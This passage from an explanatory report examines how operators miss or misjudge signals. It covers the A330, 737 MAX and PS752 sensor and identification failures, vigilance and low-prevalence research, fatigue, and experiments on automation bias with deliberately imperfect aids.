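This reversal explains only part of the accident. It began after the crew had ignored nearly a minute of accurate stall warning, and the BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by then. But it helps explain why the captain, who returned just as the warning stopped, did not recognise the stall.

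The BEA doubts that this crew was unusual, because crews in earlier incidents with false airspeeds had also tended to dismiss the stall warning. The BEA attributes much of the breakdown in the copilots' teamwork to surprise, an explanation that simulator studies of surprised pilots can test more directly. It could not assess fatigue because it had no data on the crew's sleep in Rio, though the cockpit recording contains no sign of drowsiness.

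### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The A330's automation stopped when its sensors disagreed, but the Boeing 737 MAX's kept acting on a false reading. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

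The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that followed false angle-of-attack readings. On 29 October 2018, a falsely high reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to lower the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots could reverse each movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again five seconds later while the reading stayed high. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The plane crashed, killing 157 people.

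The false angle also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings on the left lower than those on the right. Alerts showed that the readings disagreed, but the pilots had no indication that all these symptoms had one cause or which to deal with first.

Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots tested this in a simulator, but Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false angle-of-attack reading, so the control column did not shake and no disagreement alerts appeared. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts at once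 could affect pilots.

*Safety board*, a 2019 Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher, gives Boeing's position that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow an existing procedure. The flight before the Lion Air crash partly supports this. A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But that crew switched off the trim only after several activations, turned it back on once, and worked through three checklists.

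The second crash is stronger evidence against Boeing's position. The FAA had expanded the runaway-stabiliser procedure in November 2018, and the Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact the electric trim was working again, and MCAS soon lowered the nose once more.

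NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore does not establish how much the crews' performance contributed to the accidents.

### A rotated picture near Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had raised its alert level that morning because it expected a US attack. According to Iran's first factual report, as Janes (2020) summarises it, the unit's crew had moved their vehicle and failed to realign it with north.

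Such an error rotates every direction by the same angle but leaves distance, height and speed unchanged. Iran first put the error at 107 degrees and later at 105. World of Aviation reports that the airliner was flying on a course of 309 degrees, roughly north-west, and that the unit showed it on 056 degrees, roughly north-east. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The 056 figure matches an error of 107 degrees (309 + 107 − 360 = 56), although Janes notes that the report's text gives 52 degrees and its map 56.

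A crew can easily overlook this kind of fault because all the contacts rotate together and stay consistent with one another. To find it, someone has to compare the display with an outside reference, such as another radar or the known direction of the airport. A coordination centre that had cleared the flight's departure had such information, but according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the operator broke procedure by firing before the centre had confirmed the target.

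Canada, which lost 55 citizens, disputes much of this account. *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the report by the Government of Canada's forensic team, accepts that the operator probably misidentified the airliner. The team also found no evidence of premeditation, according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*. The dispute is mainly about why the misalignment occurred and why nobody corrected it.

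Iran said that the unit had moved 100 metres at 04:54 and then stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. If the radar was off during that time, the crew had little chance to notice the rotated picture. But *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, calls Iran's claim unsubstantiated. The Canadian team also found it hard to reconcile an hour on standby with Iran's statements that its air defences were on high alert.

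The team's other main objection is that Iran did not explain why the unit's commanders failed to recognise the misalignment and order the operator to stand down. The Government of Canada could not determine the coordination centre's location or its role within the air-defence command. The team also criticised Iran's military for judging the risk of misidentification low and keeping the airspace open.

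These objections reveal gaps in Iran's account but do not establish another cause. Because Iran refused the Canadian team full access to the site, the team used public sources and intelligence and could not check the alignment itself. Both governments also had an interest in the result. Canada's Prime Minister said the team's report showed Iran's account to be "disingenuous, misleading, and superficial".

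### What a system should do when its sensors disagree

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, a system can reject a faulty reading that disagrees with the other two, provided that the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three probes fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two probes will fail together on about three flights in a million. If 1% of each probe's failures come from ice that blocks all three, ice adds about ten more such flights per million and so accounts for most of the multiple failures.

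A different kind of sensor can reveal a fault that identical ones share. On an A330 with iced probes, the inertial system's ground speed stays correct, so the sudden apparent tailwind of 249 knots in the BEA's example would be a strong sign of a false airspeed. A computer could also reject physically implausible values, such as an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees just after take-off. The 60-knot rule on Flight 447 was such a check, but it discarded accurate angle-of-attack readings because the aircraft was in an extreme condition. A plausibility check might also have accepted Lion Air's 20-degree error, which a comparison with the other sensor would have exposed.

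When software rejects a reading, it should also alert the operator. On Flight 447, the absence of a stall warning could mean either that the aircraft was not stalling or that the computer lacked valid data to detect a stall. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem with missing IFF replies. A "stall warning unavailable" message would distinguish the two cases, though it would compete with other messages for the crew's attention. The BEA suggested that a permanently active stall warning might be useful in some conditions, but a false warning could then persist, as one did on a Lion Air 737 MAX throughout the flight before its crash.

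The automation must also do something while the fault lasts. The A330 handed control to two surprised pilots, and MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. A computer could instead hold a safe default, such as the procedure's pitch and thrust settings, until the ice clears from the probes, which usually takes a minute or two. Freezing the controls would not have been enough, because Flight 447's engines were at 84% when level flight required 95%. The safe default also depends on the vehicle and its location, as delivery drones with false lidar readings have shown.

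### Changes after the crashes

Airbus and Air France had started replacing the A330's probes before the accident, and the first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May 2009, one day before Flight 447 took off. That August the European regulator, EASA, made replacement compulsory and required at least two of the three probes to come from a different manufacturer. The BEA also asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect such a fault. The NTSB notes that this recommendation was closed in February 2019 with the response rated "partially adequate".

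The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required new simulator training and a working alert for when the sensors disagree. When EASA approved the aircraft in January 2021, it allowed crews to disconnect the device that shakes the control column if it activates falsely.

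The NTSB's recommendations went beyond MCAS. It wanted manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners to check whether their safety assessments had assumed an immediate, correct pilot response without considering every alert that might accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.

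## Experiments on long watches, rare targets and fatigue

Accident investigators can seldom measure how alert someone was. The BEA had no record of how Flight 447's pilots had slept in Rio, and nobody tested the Washington tower supervisor on the night of the collision. Experimenters can choose the length of a watch and the number of targets, and they know which targets their volunteers missed.

### Mackworth's clock

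During the Second World War, Allied aircrews made long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar screens for German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, well-trained and motivated observers overlooked more and more echoes as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for radar operators. Nobody knew how many submarines there were to find on a real patrol, so he built a test in which he controlled the signals. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round in regular steps and reported the occasional step of double length. They missed more of these double steps after the first half hour.

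Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, presents results from three laboratories that showed participants about 30 signals per hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

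### Lost sensitivity, a stricter threshold or a wandering gaze

Observers may detect fewer targets because their sensitivity (d′) has fallen or because their decision threshold has risen. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the threshold rose, although detections did not decline in their experiment. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found instead that d′ fell in volunteers who looked for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand.

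Raja Parasuraman partly reconciled these results in 1979. His volunteers listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with earlier ones from memory. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, as they would if the threshold had risen, but d′ fell only among people who compared tones from memory at the faster rate. The crew of the Vincennes had to make a similar comparison from memory to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, though their emergency lasted only minutes.

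A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that lost sensitivity was more common. Across 138 experimental conditions, the average effect size was 0.73, which is fairly large. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact. Volunteers in these tests often make almost no false alarms, so a stricter threshold reduces hits but cannot reduce false alarms much further. The calculated d′ then falls even if sensitivity has not changed.

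To get around the problem, Thomson's team had people watch for the names of four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other animals, which caused more false alarms. The threshold still rose over time. The researchers found no loss of sensitivity when they compared only the targets and the other animal names.

An observer may also stop looking for a while. Suppose someone with a d′ of 3 normally catches 84% of signals and gives a false alarm on 2.3% of harmless events. If that person looks away for a fifth of the time, the rates drop to 67% and 1.8%, and the formula gives a d′ of 2.5 even though the person's perception has not changed.

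In 2021 McCarley and Yamani separated these possibilities by varying the strength of the signals, because someone looking away misses strong signals as well as weak ones. They found evidence of all three: lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. Another team then applied the method to a large data set that had seemed to show lost sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead.

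The best design remedy depends on why the operator missed the target. A clearer symbol may help if the operator's sensitivity has fallen, but an operator who is looking elsewhere needs an audible alert or a warning from a colleague.

The threshold may rise because people learn how rare the signals are. In 1978 Craig examined 30 published studies and found that volunteers tended to report too many signals at first, then brought their reports closer to the true number. If so, part of the decrement is people correcting false expectations. An experienced radar operator who already knows that threats are rare might show less of a decrement but miss more signals from the start.

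### Two hours at a simulated radar

The NTSB supported its finding about the tower supervisor with research by Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone of the FAA. According to Homendy's summary, people who had been monitoring simulated air traffic for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft at the same height on the same path.

In Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), forty students watched 16 aircraft symbols, each with its height and speed beside it, for two hours. There were two kinds of event to detect. In one, three Xs replaced an aircraft's height. In the other, two aircraft on the same path had the same height, which the students could discover only by comparing the figures. An event came every 200 seconds on average and lasted up to 90 seconds.

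The students found the Xs as quickly at the end as at the beginning, but matching heights became harder to find. Among the 20 students who worked without computer help, the average time to detect a selected conflict rose from 14 seconds near the start to 24 seconds near the end. The standard deviation rose from about 7 to 16 seconds, so some people slowed much more than others.

The other 20 students had a computer aid that pointed out most matching heights but missed two conflicts, one early in the session and one late. They took 28 seconds to find the early conflict and 26 to find the late one. Relying on the aid seems to have slowed them early on, but they were no slower late in the session. Nobody in either group missed the early conflict, but nine of the 40 students missed the late one.

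Ten extra seconds would use up a quarter of the time available when an aircraft is 40 seconds away. Even so, the length of the watch may matter less than the type of event and where the observer is looking. Homendy cites a range of 14 to 204 seconds for tower controllers, from a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues. That range is far wider than the slowdown among the students, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

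### Targets that almost never appear

People miss more targets as time passes, which is the vigilance decrement, but they also miss more when targets are rare, even if they can study each image for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). Their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

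Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that after many correct "no" answers, people stop searching too soon. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), thought people might instead notice the target just after pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

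| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, all three rows give a d′ of about 3.7, so the people who missed three times as many tools were just as good at telling a tool from a toy. The false-alarm rate in the last row comes from only about six errors, so that estimate is rough. Either a stricter threshold or a habit of pressing the "no" key would produce this pattern.

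Response times suggest that habit caused at least some of the misses, because people slowed down after missing a rare tool even though nobody had told them they were wrong. When people could correct their responses, the remaining increase in misses, from 4% to 10%, was not statistically significant. But each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, and ten people per group may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

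Later researchers accept that hasty key presses explain only part of the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* limits this explanation to some circumstances, and the effect has persisted in harder searches. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that hits and false alarms usually both fall when targets are rare, which is consistent with people searching for less time and using a stricter threshold for reporting a target.

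Cox examines the role of feedback. In some other experiments, people broadened their idea of a target as real ones became rare, so they accepted more doubtful cases. Supervisors often don't learn what they missed, so it matters how people respond to rare targets when nobody corrects them.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained professionals also missed rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that players of a smartphone game about airport security were very poor at detecting the rarest items across millions of searches. Real threats in air defence may be rarer still, but when a track stays on a screen for minutes, the crew has more chances to notice it than a screener has with a bag passing through a scanner.

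### Lack of sleep, time of day and time on task

A watchkeeper at night may be short of sleep, working at an hour when the body clock promotes sleep, and already many hours into the watch. Each of these can impair performance. To isolate the effect of sleep loss, an experimenter can test the same person at the same hour after a full night's sleep and after a short one.

The standard test of sleep loss is the psychomotor vigilance task, which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. A timer appears on a screen, and the person presses a button as fast as possible. Researchers usually count a response of half a second or longer as a lapse. Partial and total sleep loss both have moderate to large effects on the results, even in three-minute versions. Three minutes is too short for performance to decline as it does over a long watch, although earlier work could still affect the result.

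*Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* examined controllers during shift work. Their lapses increased as shifts went on, and their responses became less stable, particularly at night. Some were already impaired before starting work when compared with laboratory benchmarks, which suggests that they had not recovered from earlier sleep loss. The controllers still missed few signals, and the study suggests that they were trading speed for accuracy.

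That trade is safer in some jobs than in others. A frigate moving at 17 knots travels about 4 metres in an extra half second, which hardly matters if the officer then makes the right decision, but a driver who has 1.6 seconds to start braking loses almost a third of that time. The greater danger at sea is that a tired officer falls asleep or does not take a second bearing, and button-press tests do not directly measure either.

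Separating the effects of time on watch, time of day and sleep loss also helps narrow down the explanations for accidents. The officer on the Helge Ingstad had taken over only about eight minutes before the collision, so a long watch cannot explain the error, but the hour or lack of sleep might. On the Fitzgerald, the schedule was tiring and the collision happened at about half past one in the morning, so the effects of sleep loss and time of day are hard to separate.

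### From volunteers to trained crews

Critics can fairly object that many of these experiments are dull in ways that real watches are not. Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had no air traffic training, rated their boredom at 3.1 on a nine-point scale before the session and 6.1 afterwards. Some researchers also altered the task to suit their measurements. Because d′ is hard to estimate without false alarms, they chose tasks that produced many false alarms or asked for a confidence rating after every event. In the 1970s the vigilance researcher Harry Jerison warned that such changes could remove what made the original problem worth studying.

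The signals in classic vigilance tests may be unrealistic. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these tests use brief signals, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people's performance did not decline over time when signals remained visible. But in the simulated radar experiment, conflicts stayed on the screen for 90 seconds and people still missed more of them late in the session, which is evidence that his conclusion does not apply everywhere.

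Field evidence answers part of the objection. The decline was first noticed among wartime radar crews, whose lives depended on what they detected. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies, around half of them from industry, and found that people's thresholds for reporting a target consistently became stricter with time. Their sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20% when it did. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets as a test goes on, so the decline probably doesn't depend entirely on volunteers finding the experiment pointless.

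Other field results are more reassuring. The working controllers slowed down but missed few signals. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which the rarity of disease did not significantly affect how accurately radiologists detected it. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the volunteers in the tool search answered in less than three seconds. An air-defence crew may have minutes when the first echo appears but only seconds by the time it must decide, so its risk of answering "no" too hastily could change during an encounter.

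Laboratory studies are good evidence that a particular condition can impair detection, and they can help show why, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often a trained crew will miss a contact. Most experiments test one person with one display, while crews have colleagues, alarms and other duties. The effect could be smaller in an operations room because colleagues catch mistakes, or larger because everyone assumes that someone else is watching.

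### Breaks, rotation and test targets

Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive did not prevent the decrement, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. In 1958 Jenkins gave volunteers 30 seconds off every five minutes, which greatly reduced missed signals and slowing. The same year, McCormack found that a longer break after 40 minutes improved reaction times more than a shorter one.

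These results favour short watches but do not identify one ideal length. Under their agreement, US controllers should not have to work more than two consecutive hours without a break from operational areas. That may be too long for a monotonous monitoring task, since detection slowed within two hours in the simulated radar experiments and Mackworth found more misses after 30 minutes. A busy controller's work is more varied, so neither figure gives a safe limit for a tower.

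Rotating people between positions can give them a rest from monitoring without adding staff. It also creates more handovers, and on the Helge Ingstad the outgoing watch passed on the belief that a tanker was stationary. People who rotate every 30 minutes would need a reliable way to pass on what they know and what they are unsure about. Rotation also does little to help someone who has slept badly.

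Detection of rare targets has been harder to improve. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. The only change that improved detection was adding short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

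If the bursts of test targets work by lowering the threshold, in theory they should also increase false alarms. In the earlier example, an observer with a d′ of 3 who considered both errors equally bad caught 21% of threats when one contact in 1,000 was a threat. If test targets make the observer behave as though one contact in 100 were a threat, the observer catches 49%, but false alarms rise from 0.07 to 1.2 per 1,000 harmless contacts.

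Airports already insert artificial threats into X-ray images of real bags. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that widely spaced bursts of these images can work just as well, but warns that the images may not look real enough to change screeners' beliefs about how common threats are. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check the images.

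Test targets would be riskier in a live air-defence system than in baggage screening. A screener who reports an artificial gun can learn within seconds that it was a test, and nobody is harmed. An artificial missile track could trigger the launch of a real interceptor, as Patriot's false track did in 2003. Designers would have to block firing on test tracks without delaying the response to a real attack.

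## Experiments on trusting automated identifications and alarms

In Thackray and Touchstone's simulated radar experiment, students with a computer aid were slow to find an early conflict that the aid had failed to report, probably because they were searching less. In other experiments, the aid also gives wrong advice, and researchers measure how often people follow it when their own instruments contradict it.

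### How a wrong label survives a check

Some researchers make participants click on each reading to open it, which records what they checked before accepting a machine's diagnosis. Some people accept a wrong diagnosis before opening every reading that could contradict it. A reminder to check would help them, but not those who open all the readings, notice the contradiction and decide that the machine is more likely to be right. People can also look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, much as some attentive drivers watch an automated car fail to brake and do nothing, and a reminder would not help them either.

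People can also know the correct rule and fail to follow it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which professional displays showed pilots a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

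Army researchers found a similar attitude among Patriot crews. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report that the general who asked them to study the 2003 shootdowns worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". They use the term "positive human control" only for firing decisions based on conscious problem solving, so it does not cover a crew approving whatever the system recommends.

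Automation bias may not explain the loss of the US Navy F/A-18. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 analysis in which the Patriot operator approved the recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". But if Paul Scharre's account of an automatic launch is right, nobody approved a recommendation, and the crew was mistaken about which mode the system was in.

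### The same task with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

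The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to make a needed announcement six times and gave wrong advice six times. The scores below come from the report's averages.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 5.8 | 3.6 |
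| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | about 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce, while students working alone missed 3%. They also followed the aid's wrong advice 65% of the time. They still did better overall, because with the aid they caught about 11 more of the ordinary events and got only about six more of the others wrong.

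The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94% for both announcing events and giving correct advice. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, and this feeling had a correlation of 0.66 with following wrong advice. Of the 39 students analysed, only one never followed the wrong advice, and 23% followed it all six times.

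The participants were students with a demanding joystick task and little at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained crews. But in their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove complacency. They trace both partly to attention, since an operator who seldom looks at the data has little evidence to question the machine's advice.

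Wrong advice also tends to do more harm than missing advice. In an experiment on diagnosing faults, participants whose aid gave no diagnosis took longer and lost some accuracy, but those whose aid gave a wrong one lost far more accuracy. A wrong label gives operators a reason to stop looking at the data, which they would still have to examine if they had no label.

### How reliable an aid has to be

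Skitka's figures can also be used to estimate when an aid stops being useful. Each event on which the aid was right gained the students about 0.13 correct responses, and each event on which it failed lost them about 0.52. The gains and losses balance when the share of failures f satisfies

0.52 × f = 0.13 × (1 − f)

which gives f = 0.2. An aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would therefore have done more harm than good. The calculation assumes that students would trust a worse aid just as much, which is unlikely, so the true limit was probably somewhat lower than 80% reliability. It also counts every error equally. If the errors on the 12 faulty events each did about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary miss, the aid would have been no help even at its actual reliability.

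In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies of imperfect aids. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when it was less than about 70% reliable. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, presumably because a busy operator has less time to check the aid.

The 70% figure is a rough average over very different tasks, so designers should not use it as a limit. The right limit depends on how well people do unaided, which of the aid's errors they can catch, and how much harm each error does. Reliability is also a misleading measure when threats are rare. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, an aid that labels every contact friendly is 99.9% reliable but misses every hostile one.

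### False alarms and silence

Researchers call it compliance when an operator acts on an alarm, and reliance when the operator takes the alarm's silence to mean that all is well and attends to something else. In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance, and events the alarm misses should weaken reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley reported in 2007 that an aid prone to misses reduced only reliance (assuming all is well when the aid is silent). An aid prone to false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding when the alarm sounds), and it harmed overall performance more. Operators who no longer believed the alarms apparently also stopped trusting the aid when it was silent.

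*Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, cited earlier for its discussion of Sorkin and Woods, supports the opposite view. Student pilots watched a traffic display while doing a task similar to flying. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less but did better at the flying task, and the paper concludes that an alert prone to misses does more harm. When an alert misses conflicts, the pilot has to keep watching the display, which takes attention from the controls. Whether false alarms or misses are worse therefore depends partly on what else the operator has to do.

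Field data also suggest that frequent false alarms do not always make people ignore real ones. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts at US en route control centres. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these included real conflicts, or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers were following the traffic themselves and had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so an unanswered alert did not necessarily mean that they had missed a conflict. It is unclear whether this also holds in an overloaded tower like the one at Washington.

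### Military officers and the order of evidence

An air-defence officer usually learns about a contact one item at a time. In theory the order should not matter. Suppose the odds that a contact is hostile start out even, a missing IFF reply triples them, and a course along an airway divides them by three. The odds end up even whichever item comes first.

People may not combine evidence like this. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 in which each new item moves the current belief part of the way towards certainty or towards zero. If b is the believed probability that the contact is hostile and s is the strength of the new item, then

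evidence of a threat: new b = b + s(1 − b)

evidence against a threat: new b = b − sb

An officer might start with a 50% belief that a contact is hostile, then receive one threatening and one reassuring item, each with s = 0.4. If the threatening item comes first, the belief rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the reassuring item comes first, the belief falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. The officer ends up leaning towards "friendly" in the first case and "hostile" in the second, because the latest item counts most. The opposite of the model's prediction occurs if an early item changes how people interpret the later ones, as the "F-14" label may have done on the Vincennes.

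In the 1990s Leonard Adelman and colleagues gave Patriot officers the same information about an aircraft in different orders and found that the order could change their judgements, despite their training in air defence. Automated labels can create the same problem for supervisors, because a label often appears before the supervisor has looked at anything else.

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme developed an experimental display that listed the evidence for and against each possible identity of a contact, and the assumptions behind that evidence. In simulated scenarios, experienced officers who used the display needed less discussion to clarify the situation and identified the critical contacts earlier. But the display changed several things at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of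 listing contrary evidence. Simulations also cannot show how often an officer under real attack would read the list.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment on identifying aircraft. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they next received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer.

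People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The estimated rate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

The advice was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the other half, so switching could correct a mistake or create one and is not the same as automation bias. The 16% is also a model's estimate for an AI background that few participants had. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the index, and the highest score was 0.86. The experimenters did not assign AI backgrounds, so some other difference between the groups could explain the curve.

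Another result does suggest that AI background can improve judgement as well as change how much people rely on the algorithm. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the most AI background used the algorithm's advice accurately nearly 70% of the time, compared with about half of the time for those with little.

The task was difficult for most people. Even with unlimited time, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing. Those who got every practice aircraft right later switched after AI advice in 18% of rounds, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People who have just learned that they cannot do a task have good reason to take advice, so some of this reliance was sensible given what the participants knew.

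### West Point cadets and AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

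Both percentages use a total that includes rounds with correct advice. For rounds when the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and AI background. Cadets still look less susceptible than the public, but both groups look more susceptible than they do in the earlier percentages.

Kahn and colleagues also report that each group rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people are more likely to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice. This result is doubtful. They say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, and count 1,592 such rounds for the public. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 45% of rounds, would produce about 1,580 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. If the total does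 include every such round, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had nothing to change.

The experiment also does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets scored higher in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52% for the public sample, though practice scores had no significant effect in the model on following wrong advice. The cadets also took part three years later, when more people had used AI tools, and all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

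Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. Both varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the limit applied to the first identification. People in the original experiment switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but possibly because they could see less. The cadet study also did not test what happens when an aid gives no alert. Missing a threat in that situation may be the error that a supervisor watching for a rare threat is most likely to make.

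Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner. The Navy's inquiry supports only part of this. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's climb and transponder code, but what the crew disregarded or misread was data they still had to interpret, not a clear "airliner" label.

### Warnings, training and a second person

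Skitka's second experiment tested several inexpensive remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every piece of advice. Some learned in training that they must check the advice, and others also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes.

Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person made a detectable difference. The experimenters told both members of a pair to monitor the system, but the second person also had multiplication problems to solve, and each may have assumed that the other was checking. Telling students that they must check the advice did not significantly reduce errors either.

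Explaining the bias was more effective. Students who received this training followed wrong advice an average of 2.6 times out of six, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training and 3.3 for those only told to check. This partly contradicts Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although the students still followed over 40% of the wrong advice. The training had no effect on events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because it taught students to question the aid's messages and these events produced none.

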